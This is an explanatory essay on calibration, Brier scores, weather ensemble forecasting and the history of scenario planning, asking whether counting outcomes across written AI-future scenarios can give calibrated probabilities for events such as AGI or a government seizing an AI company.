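# Can sampled narrative scenarios yield calibrated forecasts of advanced AI?

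## Forecasts, scenarios and what calibration means

A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, with causes and an order in time. For example, a scenario might describe a cyberattack that leads a government to seize an artificial intelligence (AI) company, whose rivals then merge. Researchers, officials and forecasters have written many scenarios about advanced AI, and sometimes publish several together, as a scenario set, to show a range of futures. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how probable an outcome is, that people can later check against events, such as "There is a 15% chance that a government takes control of a leading AI company before 2030."

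Weather services estimate the chance of rain by running a model many times and taking the share of runs that turn out wet. Suppose someone gathers ten written AI futures, and in eight of them a government takes control of a leading AI company before 2030. Whether we can likewise put the probability of a takeover at 80% depends on where the ten stories came from, and on what "80%" means for an event that will happen once or not at all.

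### Probability as frequency and as belief

One tradition equates probability with frequency, so the probability of heads is the share of heads in some run of tosses. But a coin tossed exactly once comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever its bias, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it affects every event that cannot repeat, such as a particular presidential election or a first seizure of an AI company.

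A rival tradition treats probability as a degree of belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it through betting. Your probability for an event is 0.8 if you would buy or sell, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This definition works easily for one-off events. But the most permissive form of this view requires only that a person's numbers obey the rules of probability and change properly with new evidence, and many crazy opinions meet those requirements.

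Frank Ramsey, who helped to found the belief view in the 1920s, suggested judging beliefs against observed frequencies. If someone habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, he said, their confidence that the next one is unwholesome should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Ramsey was assessing the habit across all the toadstools it covers, and calibration applies the same idea to forecasters.

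### Probability by counting

When a probability is too hard to calculate, it can be estimated by counting cases, provided the cases come from the right source. *The Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987) reprints the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollections of playing solitaire in 1946 while recovering from an illness. Ulam wanted to know the chance of winning a game of Canfield. After spending a lot of time on the combinatorics, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins.

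Ulam and John von Neumann developed the idea into the Monte Carlo method and used it to study neutrons in nuclear weapons. A computer follows one neutron at a time. At each collision, a random number determines whether the neutron scatters, is absorbed by a nucleus or splits one. If the physical probability of absorption is 30%, then 30% of the random numbers must lead to absorption. After the computer has simulated thousands of these histories, the share that end a certain way is an estimate of the probability of that ending.

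Two kinds of error can affect the estimate. The first comes from having few draws. If an event occurs in a share p of N independent draws, the typical error is √(p(1−p)/N), which is about 13 percentage points for 8 out of 10 and about 1.3 for 800 out of 1,000. The second comes from drawing from the wrong distribution. More draws don't reduce this error, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

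An author may choose a plot because it is vivid, because a client asked about it or because a colleague wrote a similar story, so ten written scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures. If an event happens in eight of the ten, that share mainly reflects what authors chose to write. It could still be close to the true probability if they wrote more scenarios featuring likelier events, but counting the scenarios doesn't make it any closer.

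### Calibration

Anyone can still adopt the 80% as a forecast, and the question is then how such forecasts turn out. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecasting method as calibrated if the events to which it gives probability p occur with relative frequency p. For example, about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen.

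Here is an invented example. Ana and Ben each answer the same 140 yes-or-no questions, using only three probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts each made | Came true for Ana | Came true for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 (20%) | 18 (36%) |
| 50% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| 80% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 32 (64%) |

Ana is calibrated. Ben is overconfident, because his unlikely events happen too often and his likely ones not often enough. Even good forecasters rarely have records as neat as Ana's. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance, anywhere from 7 to 13 of them could easily happen. Ben had 18, and a calibrated forecaster would get that many or more less than one time in a hundred.

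None of this could come from a single forecast. If Ben gives one event 80% and it fails to happen, he may have been wrong or unlucky. For this reason, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a guide to checking forecasts, calls for checking forecasters' probabilities in sets.

Forecasters also need a record of past forecasts to correct their probabilities. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published a run of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale. Ben could likewise read his own "80%" as 64% from now on.

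### Calibrated and useless

Of the 140 questions, 70 resolved yes. Suppose a third forecaster, Cora, knows only that about half of such questions do, and answers 50% to every one. Cora is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts give no information about which events to expect.

Meteorologists know that a forecaster can be calibrated but uninformative by always quoting the long-run average for the place and season. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a signal, then drew an outcome scattered around that signal. An ideal forecaster saw the signal and gave the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same, wider distribution every time. Two others saw the signal but distorted it. The standard calibration check tests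 whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, and all four forecasters passed or came so close that the eye couldn't tell the difference. The paper calls this result "disconcerting" and recommends looking for the sharpest forecasts, meaning the most concentrated ones, among those that are calibrated.

Sharpness alone is easy, since anyone can say 99%. An informative forecaster also has what meteorologists call resolution, the ability to sort events into groups that happen at different rates. Ana has resolution and Cora has none. The events Ana gave an 80% chance happened four times as often as those she gave 20%.

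The better calibrated of two forecasters can be the less accurate one. Suppose one event happens and another does not. A forecaster who gave both 50% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gave 90% to the event that happened and 10% to the other is off by ten percentage points at each probability, but was closer to the truth on both events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, some philosophers think calibration is a poor measure of degrees of belief for reasons like this.

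### The Brier score

A single number can take in both calibration and informativeness. For each forecast, write p for the stated probability and count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* puts it, is the mean of the squared differences:

Brier score = mean of (p − outcome)²

Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and 1 means being certain and wrong every time. Take three forecasts:

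- 80%, and the event happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 50%, and it did not happen: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25
- 20%, and it did not happen: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The mean is 0.33 / 3 = 0.11. Saying 50% all three times would have scored 0.25.

Brier wanted a score that nobody could game, because forecasters under other systems had found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Squaring the errors prevents this. If you believe an event has probability p but state q, your expected score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which rearranges to (q−p)² + p(1−p). Only the first term depends on the forecast you state, and it is zero only when you state what you believe.

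The formula gives Ana 0.186, Cora 0.250 and Ben 0.254 on the table above. Ben does slightly worse than Cora, who knows nothing about any particular question, even though his 80% events came true far more often than his 20% events. If he restated his 20% and 80% forecasts as 36% and 64%, his score would fall to 0.236 and he would beat her. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. For Ben these are 0.018, 0.014 and 0.250, so his penalty for miscalibration is larger than his credit for resolution.

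The last term makes raw scores hard to compare across different sets of questions. When events are rare, forecasters can score well just by always giving low probabilities. For example, someone who had given human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving in each month since 2015 would have an excellent Brier score, but we could infer almost nothing from it about how well they judge when such AI will arrive.

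### Events that happen once

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work, will arrive at most once. Calibration can still apply to forecasts of it, because calibration describes a forecaster or method over many questions, and each question can concern a unique event. Ana's 50 forecasts at 80% might cover an election, a chip shortage, a court ruling and 47 other one-off events. The term applies to the set of answers she reaches in a given way, not to a single answer such as "30% by 2030".

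The counting rule can be tested the same way. Someone could treat the share of stories in a set that contain an event as that event's probability, then compare these probabilities with what happened across many sets. If events in 80% of the stories came true about 80% of the time, there would be some reason to trust the rule, however the writers had chosen their plots.

A forecaster can be calibrated over a mixed set of questions and still be badly calibrated on one type, because a large group of easy questions hides the errors on a small group of hard ones. The meteorologists' guide warns about this when it discusses pooling forecasts from different conditions. A record of 200 questions about next quarter's AI test scores and two about social upheaval effectively measures calibration only on test scores.

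That worry is central to the account of AGI forecasting in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization. The researchers first note that no AGI forecast had resolved, so nobody could score forecasters on AGI itself. Old predictions offer little help because most were informal and vague. The researchers cite an analysis of 95 of them in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

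Their second point is that forecasting skill may not transfer between kinds of questions. Someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named test by a named date, but poorly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. They also cite a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-term questions) and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured argument. At least one group must be badly wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The study finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the field relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

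The evidence suggests that calibration on short-term forecasts may not transfer to long-term ones, but it doesn't establish that it does not transfer. If someone were grossly overconfident about next year's AI models, that would be a good reason to discount their date for AGI. A good record on those models would remove that reason, but it wouldn't prove much about the date.

### What would count as an answer

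Whether an AGI forecast has resolved also depends on whose definition of AGI it uses. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced in 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model met a definition the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. Someone who had forecast AGI by 2026 under that definition could claim to have been right, but the announcement does not settle forecasts made under other definitions. In July 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus still had two questions open, one on the first "weakly general" AI (central estimate September 2027) and one on the first general AI (November 2030).

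The wording of a forecasting question can shift the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A probability for "AGI" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone. A few milestones recur in discussions of advanced AI.

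AGI, as defined in the RAND study, means systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Automated coding is the stage at which AI can take over programming from an AI company's human engineers. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Evaluators publish new time horizons as new models come out, so a forecaster can build a scored record on them within a year or two. Forecasts of AGI, automated coding or superintelligence can't be scored until people agree that a system has reached the relevant threshold.

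## How weather ensembles turn model runs into probabilities

A traditional weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculates how that state will change, one short time step at a time. Given the same inputs, the model produces the same forecast every time. To get a probability, forecasters run it many times with small differences and count how many runs produce a given outcome. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The ensemble's spread is how much its members differ, usually expressed as a standard deviation.

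### Why one run is not enough

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied systems whose equations contain no randomness but whose behavior never repeats, such as a set of three equations for convection in a heated layer of fluid. He showed that two imperceptibly different states of such a system can evolve into considerably different ones. Since nobody can observe the atmosphere without error, he concluded that an acceptable prediction of its exact state in the distant future may be impossible. Källén, in *20 years of ensemble prediction*, recounts two early estimates of how far ahead prediction was possible, about a week in 1957 and about two weeks from Lorenz in 1969.

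Those limits are averages. In Lorenz's equations, small errors grow explosively from some starting states and slowly from others, and the atmosphere behaves the same way. In *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018), Palmer, who led the development of ensembles at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the example of the October 1987 storm over southern England, which forecasters missed. He argues that knowing the forecast for that day was likely to be wrong would not have helped much. People needed to know that hurricane-force gusts were possible, and an ensemble in which some members produced the storm could have warned them.

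### From Epstein's equations to repeated runs

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed calculating the uncertainty directly. Epstein's method computed how the mean, variance and covariance of the model's variables change over time, according to *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (Lewis, 2014). But the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of variables, so a model with a million variables has about 500 billion variances and covariances to track.

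In 1974, Cecil Leith suggested a method that needed less computation than Epstein's. Lecture slides from ECMWF present it as the practical version of Epstein's idea. Forecasters draw a sample of starting states that are all consistent with the observations, run the ordinary model from each, and calculate probabilities from the results. This is the Monte Carlo method that Ulam and von Neumann had used on neutrons. Leith found that it worked adequately only if the sample represented the real distribution of possible states. According to the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), he also found that the average of the runs is statistically a more reliable forecast than any single run.

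The UK Met Office began running a small ensemble for monthly forecasts in November 1985, which Palmer believes was the first to run in real time. Its seven members started from successive estimates of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart.

Ensemble forecasts of daily weather followed in December 1992. *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center* (Tracton and Kalnay, 1993) describes the American system, which produced 14 forecasts for the same ten days instead of one. The center had no extra computing power, so it freed up time for the additional runs by making the model coarser. A model with a 210 km grid ran about nine times faster than one with a 105 km grid, and in a trial of 39 forecasts, switching to the coarser grid after day five made almost no difference to skill over days six to ten. ECMWF started its ensemble the same month, running 33 members on a 210 km grid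 three times a week. Its physics-based ensemble now has a 9 km grid and 50 members with altered starting states, plus one that starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere's state.

### Making the members differ

Adding random noise to the starting states doesn't work well as a way to vary them. When an ECMWF researcher tried it, the noise faded in the model instead of growing, so the runs stayed too similar.

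ECMWF therefore looks for the small changes that grow fastest over the first two days, which it calculates as the "singular vectors" of the model's equations. The American center used a method called breeding. Its forecasters added a small disturbance, ran the model, shrank the resulting difference back to the disturbance's original size, and repeated the process until the growing patterns dominated. Since 2010, ECMWF has also varied the starting state by estimating it several times, with slightly adjusted observations each time.

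ECMWF chose singular vectors because they produce enough spread, although they are not a random sample of the errors that observers make. The case for them depends on how well the forecasts perform. In 2016 the spread of ECMWF's ensemble closely matched its errors, while the American and British ensembles, which didn't use singular vectors, were noticeably too narrow. ECMWF's ensemble also became much too narrow when the singular vectors were removed.

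Varying only the starting state left out a second kind of uncertainty, error in the model itself. A model can't calculate each cloud when its grid boxes are many kilometers across, so it uses approximate formulas for the clouds' average effect. Palmer recalls that the early ECMWF ensemble, which left out this error, was somewhat too narrow by day seven outside the tropics and far too narrow by day three within them. Larger changes to the starting states could have corrected the spread at day seven, but only by making it too wide at the beginning.

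In 1998 ECMWF began to randomize the combined effect of these formulas during each run. Palmer reports that a refined version of the scheme improved scores for probability forecasts in the tropics by the equivalent of about four days. He and a colleague had rejected the simpler option of varying the numbers inside each formula. That would have left the form of every formula unchanged, and Palmer thought the form could be wrong too.

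### Counting members and correcting the count

The members of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble differ only through random changes, so they are statistically indistinguishable, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) points out. Each therefore gets a weight of 1/50. In the American ensemble of 1992, some runs had started up to two days earlier than others and tended to be less accurate, so Tracton and Kalnay suggested giving those runs less weight.

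In an invented example, a town's forecasters define a rainy day as one with at least 1 mm of rain, and 15 of the 50 ensemble members predict that much for Saturday, so the raw probability is 30%. The forecasters then look up the 200 earlier days on which exactly 15 members predicted rain, and find that 84 of them, or 42%, were rainy. If 30% had been right, they would have expected about 60 rainy days, give or take six or seven, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. They announce a 42% chance of rain for Saturday.

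On those 200 days, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.258 to 0.244. Most of the score remains, because the correction doesn't show which of the 200 days will be wet.

A reliability diagram applies the same check to every level of probability. It plots forecast probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, so reliable forecasts lie on the diagonal. Our 30% forecasts would appear above the diagonal, at 42%. If the same system's 80% forecasts came true 68% of the time, they would appear below it. A curve that is too high on the left and too low on the right indicates overconfidence, and an ensemble that is too narrow tends to produce this shape. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) note in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that having few members can also tilt the curve this way, even when the members are consistent with the truth.

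### Checking the spread

A reliability diagram covers one event, such as 1 mm of rain. For quantities like temperature, forecasters have two other checks, both based on the idea that the real outcome should behave like one more member of a good ensemble.

One check compares spread with error. Suppose the outcome and the n members are all independent draws from a distribution with variance σ². The outcome's squared distance from the ensemble mean will then average σ² for the outcome's own scatter, plus σ²/n because the mean of n members is slightly off. Over many forecasts, then:

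mean squared error of the ensemble mean = (1 + 1/n) × average variance of the members

With 50 members the adjustment is only 2%, so spread and error should be almost equal. Forecasters usually report the ratio of spread to error. A ratio below 1 suggests the ensemble is too narrow, and a ratio above 1 suggests it is too wide. A model that is always too warm will also have a low ratio, because its bias adds to the error.

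The other check is the rank histogram. Sorting the 50 members from coldest to warmest leaves 51 slots for the observed temperature, including one below all the members and one above them. If the outcome is interchangeable with the members, it is equally likely to fall in each slot, so the slots should fill evenly over many forecasts. The outcome should then fall outside the ensemble 2/51 of the time, or about 4%. If the ensemble is too narrow, the outer slots fill up and the histogram is U-shaped. If it is too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. A slope indicates bias.

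An ensemble can pass both checks and still give bad probabilities. The rank histogram is the ensemble version of the percentile check, and distorted forecasts passed that check in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. Comparing spread with error can also mislead. Dirkson and Buehner show that tuning an ensemble until its spread matches its error can make the forecasts worse.

Calibration for one kind of outcome also doesn't guarantee calibration for another. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) tested an ensemble made by randomly altering the internal numbers of GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model. Ten days ahead, the ratio of spread to error was close to 1 at individual locations. For the average over all locations it was 3.2, because each member's forecast was slightly too high or too low almost everywhere, and those offsets don't cancel in an average.

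### How narrow raw ensembles are

Ensembles are still often too narrow. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) reports a spread only 0.43 times the error for a 16-member ensemble that predicts rain from radar images, and describes this as usual for such ensembles. *Vernier* (2026) reports on a 64-member ensemble for local surface weather. The observed wind was weaker than in all 64 members 11.6% of the time and stronger than in all of them 2.6% of the time. In a calibrated ensemble, each figure would be about 1.5%.

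Ensembles often have too little spread for their errors in the first hours of a forecast. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the ratio of spread to error rose from 0.43–0.68 at the start, depending on the variable, to 0.91–1.10 after a day. *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) reported U-shaped histograms, a sign of too little spread, at six hours. They had flattened by days 10 to 15, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble showed a similar pattern.

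### Correcting a whole distribution

Changing 30% to 42% repairs the forecast of a single event. A method called nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression repairs the whole distribution. Write m for the mean of the members and s² for their variance. The method assumes that the outcome follows a bell curve with

mean = a + b·m

variance = c + d·s²

and chooses the four constants that would have given the best scores on past forecasts from the same system. The constants a and b remove bias. The constant c adds uncertainty that the ensemble misses every day, and d determines how far the corrected variance rises and falls with the ensemble's own. If d turns out to be zero, the ensemble's spread held no usable information, and every forecast gets the same width.

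For example, suppose the members average 20°C with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and past forecasts give a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.2. The corrected mean is 20.5°C. The corrected variance is 1 + 1.2 × 2.25 = 3.7, so the standard deviation is about 1.9°C. A bell curve with the raw mean and spread gives about a 2% chance of passing 23°C, while one with the corrected values gives about 10%. A moderate error in the spread can greatly change the probability of an unusual event.

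Scientists at Risk Management Solutions, a private company, published the method in 2004 as a way to price contracts that pay out according to the weather. They were the first to show that using the ensemble's spread could beat a regression on the ensemble's mean alone. Whether the spread helps depends on the forecasting system, the variable and how far ahead the forecast is.

### Machine-learned ensembles

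Since 2024, models that learn from past weather have matched or beaten the physics-based ensembles on many measures. One of them, Google DeepMind's GenCast, learned from reconstructed weather for 1979 to 2018. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes how it forecasts in 12-hour steps. At each step, GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into a new state of the atmosphere that fits the previous two. Different noise produces a different ensemble member, and one 15-day run takes about eight minutes.

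Price and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast and ECMWF on 2019 weather. GenCast scored better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Its ratio of spread to error was just under 1 and its rank histograms were mostly flat. They also built a version without the random noise at each step, so its members differed only in their starting states. That version was consistently overconfident, with U-shaped histograms. ECMWF's early physics-based ensemble had much the same problem.

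On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, daily alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS ENS produces 51 forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based ensemble and with about a thousandth of the energy, but it still relies on the physics-based system to estimate the starting state. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble. In training, the model produces two members at a time and receives a score that extends the Brier score from single events to whole distributions. The score is better when the members are close to the outcome and worse when they are too alike.

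Even so, AIFS ENS had too wide a spread for a range of upper-air variables. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because it started from the physics-based ensemble's initial states, which ECMWF had spread widely enough to suit a model with larger errors. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) also warns that training on an ensemble score does not guarantee calibration. Its main model's spread was within 4% of its error from day three onward, but a variant with six-hour steps had a spread up to 15% larger than its error for one variable.

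Because learned models take little computing power to run, researchers can also make very large ensembles. In *Huge ensembles*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) trained 29 models separately and ran each from 256 starting states for every day of summer 2023, giving 7,424 members per day. The overall score was less than 5% better than with 58 members, but the larger ensemble helped with rare events. In one forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of 58 members showed extreme heat, an estimate of 17% with an uncertainty of about ten points either way from sampling error alone. With 7,424 members, the estimate was 18%, give or take one point.

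Extra members can't remove a bias that all 29 models share, but the larger ensemble included real events that smaller ones missed. When Kansas City reached a heat index of 43°C on 23 August, none of ECMWF's members from ten days earlier had matched both the temperature and the humidity, but some of the 7,424 had. Across the summer, ECMWF's ensemble had no member warm enough in 3.5% of cases. A perfectly calibrated 50-member ensemble would have none warm enough about 2% of the time, so many of ECMWF's misses come from having only 50 members.

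### Five conditions

The method depends on five conditions, and none of them is specific to weather.

1. The generator, meaning whatever produces the runs, has to track the real system. Palmer judges most ensemble forecasts for the coming days reliable, but many forecasts of a whole season's rainfall are far from it, and he attributes this to errors in the models.

2. The variation between runs has to represent real uncertainty, about both the starting point and the generator itself. Fifty runs that differ only by noise the model smooths away will agree closely, however uncertain the weather is.

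3. People have to be able to count the outcomes by a fixed rule. This is easy for 1 mm of rain and harder for whole weather patterns. Tracton and Kalnay grouped the 14 forecasts of 3 February 1993 by similarity, and treated the largest group, with seven members, as the most probable scenario. They counted two forecasts as similar if their correlation was above 0.60. A different threshold could have produced different groups, and so different probabilities.

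4. Forecasters have to check many forecasts against events. The correction from 30% to 42% needed 200 earlier days with the same count, and a weather service that forecasts daily for hundreds of towns can collect those quickly.

5. Forecasters have to correct the raw figures from past errors, which works only while the system that made the errors stays much the same. In May 2026 ECMWF had to release a new version of AIFS ENS on the same day as an upgrade to its physics-based system, because the old version performed worse with the upgraded system's starting states. Those starting states were more accurate than before, according to ECMWF (2026), but the learned model had been tuned to the old ones.

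A good record of past forecasts and their outcomes can make up for a flawed generator. Without one, the raw share of runs in which an event occurs is only as good as the generator and the variation put into it, and nobody can tell how far off that share is.

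## Why scenario planners leave probabilities out

Scenario planners usually work with between two and five futures, far fewer than weather services do, and most refuse on principle to assign probabilities to them. They consider the future too open for probabilities, and they think managers misuse the numbers.

### From nuclear war to oil

Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the principle of omitting probabilities to Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Kahn wrote hypothetical sequences of events leading to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and used them to convince the US Air Force that events could lead to many different outcomes, some better than others. He presented these scenarios as possibilities to plan with, not predictions, so he had no use for probabilities.

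After Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in the 1960s, two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, asked him whether scenarios could help businesses. Kahn's scenarios were paths leading out of the present, but Wilson and Wack used the word for alternative end states, regardless of how the world might reach them. Wilson's team gave intuitive probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market in 1980, while Wack's team gave none to its two futures for the oil industry up to 2000. Wack believed that statistical forecasts had become a drug for corporate planners, and that scenarios with numbers attached would look like more of those forecasts. A colleague remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

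Wack's approach prevailed. Shell's scenarios included an oil crisis before the crises of the 1970s. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, credits the scenarios with helping Shell decide to cut capacity, which gave it an advantage over its rivals. That success doesn't show that leaving out probabilities helped, since Shell might have done just as well if it had given the crisis scenario a 20% probability.

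Wilson later joined SRI International, a consultancy that worked closely with Shell, and stopped using probabilities. Peter Schwartz, who learned the method at SRI and Shell, co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network in 1988 and spread it through a popular book, *The Art of the Long View*. Two of Kahn's RAND colleagues developed a rival method, cross-impact analysis, which calculates probabilities from estimates of how events affect one another. Far fewer planners adopted it.

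### How planners build a set

The closest thing to a standard method is "intuitive logics", which came out of Global Business Network. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, explains it with an imaginary mining company that supplies metals for car batteries and is considering its value in five years.

The company's planners first list the forces that could affect that value, such as electricity prices and charging networks. They group these forces by cause and effect, so that each group leads to a single outcome, such as the number of electric cars sold. For each of the most important groups, they choose two extreme but plausible outcomes, such as sales of 20 million and 100 million cars, or interest rates of −2% and 15%. They then take the two groups they are most uncertain about and pair each outcome of one with each outcome of the other, which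 gives four combinations. Finally, they write a story for each combination, describing the main events, their order and their causes.

A set of scenarios built this way covers the corners of the range and leaves out the middle. Suppose car sales have a 10% chance of ending up near each extreme, and interest rates independently have the same odds. Each corner then has a 1% chance, and the four scenarios together have a 4% chance. If scenarios were sampled the way a good weather ensemble is, most would fall in the other 96%.

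Planners who want more than two factors have more combinations to consider, because n factors with two outcomes each give 2ⁿ. They can reduce the number through morphological analysis, in which they compare outcomes in pairs and discard every combination containing two that can't occur together. Each incompatible pair rules out a quarter of the original combinations. The remaining combinations are consistent only in the sense that none contradicts itself. Usually too many remain to write up, so the planners have to choose among them.

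### The list of outcomes is never complete

Shell's planners avoided probabilities, arguing that probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had developed this objection by the 1950s, and Derbyshire thinks it provides the theory that scenario planning lacks.

Suppose a planner gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A colleague then thinks of a fourth and gives it 10%. The total has to stay at 100%, so the planner must lower at least one of the first three, although none of them has become harder to bring about. Shackle thought this would keep happening because people invent new strategies and react to each other's, so nobody can ever list everything they might do.

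*The Scenario Culture* (2019), a review of scenario methods in climate, energy and law, suggests answering this objection by adding a line for "something else". Shackle objected that such a line only admits that the list is incomplete. But the admission is useful. If the planner had put 25% on "something else" from the start, readers would have known how far to trust the list, and the planner could have taken the fourth outcome's 10% from that line without changing the other three probabilities. Choosing the 25% is difficult because there is little to base it on except how often earlier lists missed what happened.

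The objection also applies less widely than its supporters suggest. It is a problem when dividing 100% among a handful of scenarios, but not when estimating the probability of a single event, such as a government taking control of a leading AI company before 2030. The event either happens or doesn't, so no outcome is left out.

### Potential surprise

Shackle proposed measuring disbelief instead. For each outcome, decision-makers ask how surprised they would be if it happened, assuming they still saw the world as they do today. The answers run from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum for something that seems impossible.

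In Shackle's account, a manager deciding whether to expand a factory might rate how surprising each possible outcome would be, from 0 to 10. A gain of $10 million would be no surprise at all, a gain of $80 million rates 3, and a gain of $500 million rates 9. A loss of $60 million rates 2, and a loss of $200 million rates 9. An outcome gets more attention if it is larger and less if it is more surprising. Here the $80 million gain and the $60 million loss stand out, and Shackle called such a pair the "focus outcomes". The manager then finds the focus outcomes for not expanding, and chooses between the two pairs according to their own appetite for uncertainty.

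Surprise ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. Several rival outcomes can all rate zero, and adding a new outcome doesn't change the existing ratings. Scenario planners' "plausibility" works the same way. Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, of the "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's practice.

But the surprise ratings carry very little information. An outcome with a 10% chance and one with a 90% chance can both get a rating of zero. Someone who would be unsurprised by either fast or slow AI progress can't be wrong either way, so nobody can test their ratings for calibration. We could only check whether events they had called astonishing kept happening.

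### Long-range change has no frequencies

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. He contrasted these with roulette, which he did not consider uncertain in this sense, and the weather, which he called "only moderately uncertain".

Shackle explained the difference through what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them. Shell could not repeat a capacity cut a thousand times under much the same conditions, as one can with a coin toss, and count how often it worked, because the first cut would have changed both the company and its market.

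This argument rules out treating probabilities as frequencies, but not as degrees of belief. Derbyshire accepts that defenders of subjective probability can answer Shackle this way, and relies instead on the objection that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Millett argues that scenarios are exercises in expert judgment, with or without numbers. In his view, having to give numbers makes people explain their judgments, so that colleagues can criticize and revise them as news comes in.

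Derbyshire and colleagues raise a subtler objection, that the same probability can rest on very different evidence. They use an older example in which a woman is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and thinks they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might give each player a 50% chance of winning in all three matches. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest that planners should rank uncertainties by how complete the evidence is, an idea they take from Keynes.

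That is a good reason to describe the evidence alongside the number, but not to withhold the number. Her 50% forecasts could be perfectly calibrated over many matches between players she had never heard of, though they would be uninformative, like Cora's.

A more serious problem is that decades will pass before anyone can check probabilities for 2050. Millett doesn't deal with this. He recommends probabilities when a team understands them and has the time and budget for them, and when the organization's culture and managers are comfortable with numbers. None of his conditions is about whether the team's earlier probabilities matched events.

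### Managers plan for the likeliest case

Planners also worry about how readers react to probabilities. Derbyshire cites Jefferson's account of Shell in the 1970s, where planners left probabilities out because participants focused on them and lost interest in examining futures that seemed improbable, even ones that could do great damage. Other planners add that probabilities imply more precision than anyone has, and that teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are.

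Millett replies that people don't treat scenarios without probabilities equally either. In his experience, teams and executives favor the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's biases and wishful thinking. Probabilities force them to look at likely scenarios they would rather ignore.

Both accounts come from practitioners describing their own methods. Jefferson worked at Shell, and Millett spent much of his career running scenario projects that used probabilities. Both tendencies may be real, and it would take experiments on scenario users to show which is stronger.

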